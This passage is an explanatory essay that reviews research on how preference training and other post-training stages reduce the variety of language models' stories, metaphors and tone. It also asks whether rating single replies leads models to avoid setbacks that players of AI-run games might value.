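Later work suggests that the training data matters as much as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two lines of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through the same three stages. The Think line learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, and the Instruct line used a broader mix. Averaged over 15 tasks, these are the changes in variety of meaning, as percentages of the base model's variety:

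| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Preference training appeared to have little effect in the Think line, but in the larger OLMo model that Li and colleagues tested, stylistic variety fell most at DPO, the preference-training stage. Further fine-tuning can reverse some of the loss. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model, and its broader data restored a median of 40% of what that model had lost.

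Post-training made the models' stories less varied but probably more coherent. By one measure, 16 stories from the base model were as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while both finished models scored about 2.6. But an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO, kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of their comparisons. The judge may have the same stylistic biases as the finished models, but a margin that large probably also reflects real gains in coherence.

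The finished Think model's stories also used a more varied vocabulary than the base model's, but their meanings were more alike. A player might therefore need several sessions to notice that the game master keeps telling the same story in different words.

Whether preference training reduces *useful* variety depends on how one counts. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that a bad story shouldn't count. For two stories with quality scores $V_1$ and $V_2$ and similarity $s$, all between 0 and 1, they define the useful difference as

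$$V_1V_2(1-s)$$

Suppose a base model writes two rather incoherent stories, each with a quality of 0.3, and the similarity between them is 0.2. Their useful difference is $0.3\times0.3\times0.8=0.072$. A finished model writes two good stories, each with a quality of 0.8, and the similarity between them is 0.6. Their useful difference is $0.8\times0.8\times0.4=0.256$, more than three times as large, although the stories are much more alike.

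Shypula and colleagues found that in creative writing, preference-tuned models had less variety than SFT models before adjusting for quality, and more after. An AI model judged both quality and similarity. This is good evidence against the idea that preference training simply makes models less creative. It is less reassuring for someone who plays every week, who has already rejected incoherent game masters and wants to know how much the good stories differ. The researchers tested something close to this only for computer programs, where preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among the programs that worked.

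### The same river from every model

Switching models won't help a player who is bored with one if they all write alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

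Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study has no human comparison, which makes its similarity scores hard to interpret. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 even when the two answers responded to the same request with different ideas, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. Some of the effect remains, since the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

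Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. The models called time a river in 80.5% of 750 answers. The other answers included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, so the models can produce alternatives without retraining. Metaphors for time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety.

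In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 102 people and 22 models three standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. Individually, the models did at least as well as people, but their answers resembled one another much more than people's did. This held with only one model per developer. Asking the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied.

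None of this isolates the effect of preference training, because all of Wenger and Kenett's models were finished assistants. Models from different developers also learn from much of the same web text, and some learn from one another's output. Typicality bias among raters could push them all towards the river, but so could frequent mentions of rivers in the shared text.

The similarity can spread to people's own writing. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, some with access to ideas from GPT-4. Six hundred other people rated the stories. Those by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided ones. Readers also found them more enjoyable and noticed more plot twists, but didn't find them funnier. The stories written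 with access to AI ideas were also more like one another. Each writer had a good reason to use the model, and readers couldn't see the loss of variety from a single story. The experiment didn't include a base model, so it can't show which stage of training produced the similar ideas.

### Tone depends on what developers reward

Some older evidence suggests that RLHF makes models' tone more positive. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports a finding that RLHF models expressed better sentiment than their base models towards every class of people tested. This does not show that they write kinder villains, and studies of humour suggest that the direction of the effect depends on the goal.

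*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) compares models trained with RLHF on three separate rewards. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B are below, with each reward named after the score it raised:

| Trained on | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward | 0.69 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Humour reward | −0.80 | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness reward | −0.80 | −0.90 | 0.43 |

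The same method raised the model's humour score or lowered it sharply, depending on the reward, and three other models showed the same pattern. One of the methods that pursued all three goals together scored above zero on each, but only 0.21 for humour. High scores don't prove that people found the output funny, but the result suggests that a developer who rewarded menace could get more of it, with some loss of other qualities.

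Research on humour also gives a reason not to treat raters as one audience. *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), which describes an entry in a joke-writing competition, notes that people often disagree about what is funny. The entrants generated a deliberately varied pool of jokes, then picked from it using a model trained on about 2,500 human comparisons. Using that model only for selection keeps the generator's variety, whereas RLHF would have changed the generator itself. *HumorGen* (2026) likewise warns that many preference methods can be unstable when tastes differ this much.

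Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer and found that reward models matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed, even if the answers were of similar overall quality. A merciless game is likely to divide people in this way, so a reward model could misjudge it even if it had as many fans as critics.

The claim about pictures rests on weaker evidence. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, on Gwern.net, attributes two things to preference learning: "the Midjourney look", a recognisable sameness in that generator's images, and language models' strong tendency to rhyme when writing poetry. Both are a critic's observations rather than measurements. To test the claim for images or music, researchers could save a generator before and after training on ratings, give both versions the same prompts and have people compare the two sets of outputs for variety as well as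 appeal.

In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve finished models for essays and counted the em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, with individual essays ranging from 0.33 to 17.12.

Freeburg argues that models learn a slight tendency to use em dashes from web text, and that each developer's post-training then strengthens or removes it. The evidence for removal is thin, since Llama's base model used only four em dashes in 8,186 words and its finished version used none in 9,241. If both versions used them at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's sample about 5% of the time. The evidence for strengthening is indirect, because Freeburg couldn't test OpenAI's base models, which aren't public.

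Finished models clearly differ, however, even within a single company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used just 1.43 dashes per 1,000 words. Developers differ in their example responses and default instructions as well as their preference data, so one can't attribute all of the variation to RLHF. But a uniform effect of post-training would not produce such different habits.

### Judging one reply at a time

Rating methods could favour pleasing replies even if raters have no particular taste for gentleness. In the standard setup that Kirk and colleagues used, the reward model scores each response to a prompt separately. In a game, the prompt would contain the story so far, and the response would be only the next reply. Its score wouldn't depend on what the model wrote for anyone else or on what happens later in the story.

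Narrowing happens partly because training doesn't compare a reply with the others the model gives. A rater may reasonably choose the river metaphor every time, without knowing that the model gives it to four people in five. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is meant to protect some variety, but the score doesn't reward it. Chung and colleagues' altered version of DPO adds that comparison with other replies.

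The lack of information about later events matters most for setbacks. Suppose that a hero's fall from the train makes the current reply 2 points less enjoyable than a safe landing, but makes each later scene half a point more enjoyable because the player now knows that the hero can be hurt. After four more scenes, the two versions are level, and after that the fall is ahead. In general, a setback that costs $d$ points now and adds $g$ points to each of the next $k$ scenes is worthwhile if

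$$kg>d$$

A rater who judges only the current reply sees the 2-point loss but not the later gains. A model trained on that rater's choices will learn to let the hero land safely.

This argument can't explain mild short stories or pleasant poems. People who compared West and Potts's four-line poems read each one to the end, and readers in Sears and Weisberg's experiment rated complete stories, so both groups had seen any payoff before they gave their ratings. If such ratings favour gentle work, the reason must be something else, such as taste, ease of reading or the difference between a first impression and a lasting one.

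Even for games, only part of the argument has support. RLHF often scores single replies, and Juul's experiment with a snake game and Abuhamdeh and colleagues' experiment on narrow wins suggest that people can value danger once a game is over. But neither experiment compared these later opinions with ratings made during a setback, so the players might have enjoyed the danger at the time too.

Raters may also be able to anticipate where a reply will lead. A reader can recognise a good cliffhanger without seeing the next chapter, and an experienced player may prefer the broken leg because they expect it to make a better story. Giving raters more of the conversation would help only partly. Olmo 3's Instruct line included some preference pairs from longer conversations, but a judge who sees the earlier turns still can't see how the chosen reply will work out.

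Rating whole sessions would capture the delayed benefit but take far more work. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two versions takes about 64 ratings of each. If one fall changes the rating of an entire evening by only a tenth of a standard deviation, detecting the difference takes about 1,600 ratings of each version, and each rating requires an evening of play. Developers therefore have a practical reason to rate single replies, even if they know what this leaves out.

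Researchers could test the argument by giving half of the players' characters a lasting injury, then asking all players to rate that scene immediately and the whole session at the end. If players with injured characters rated the scene lower than the other players did but the session higher, training on single-reply ratings would be teaching models to remove something that players value. If they rated both lower, the problem would be the injury itself, and changing when people rate wouldn't help.
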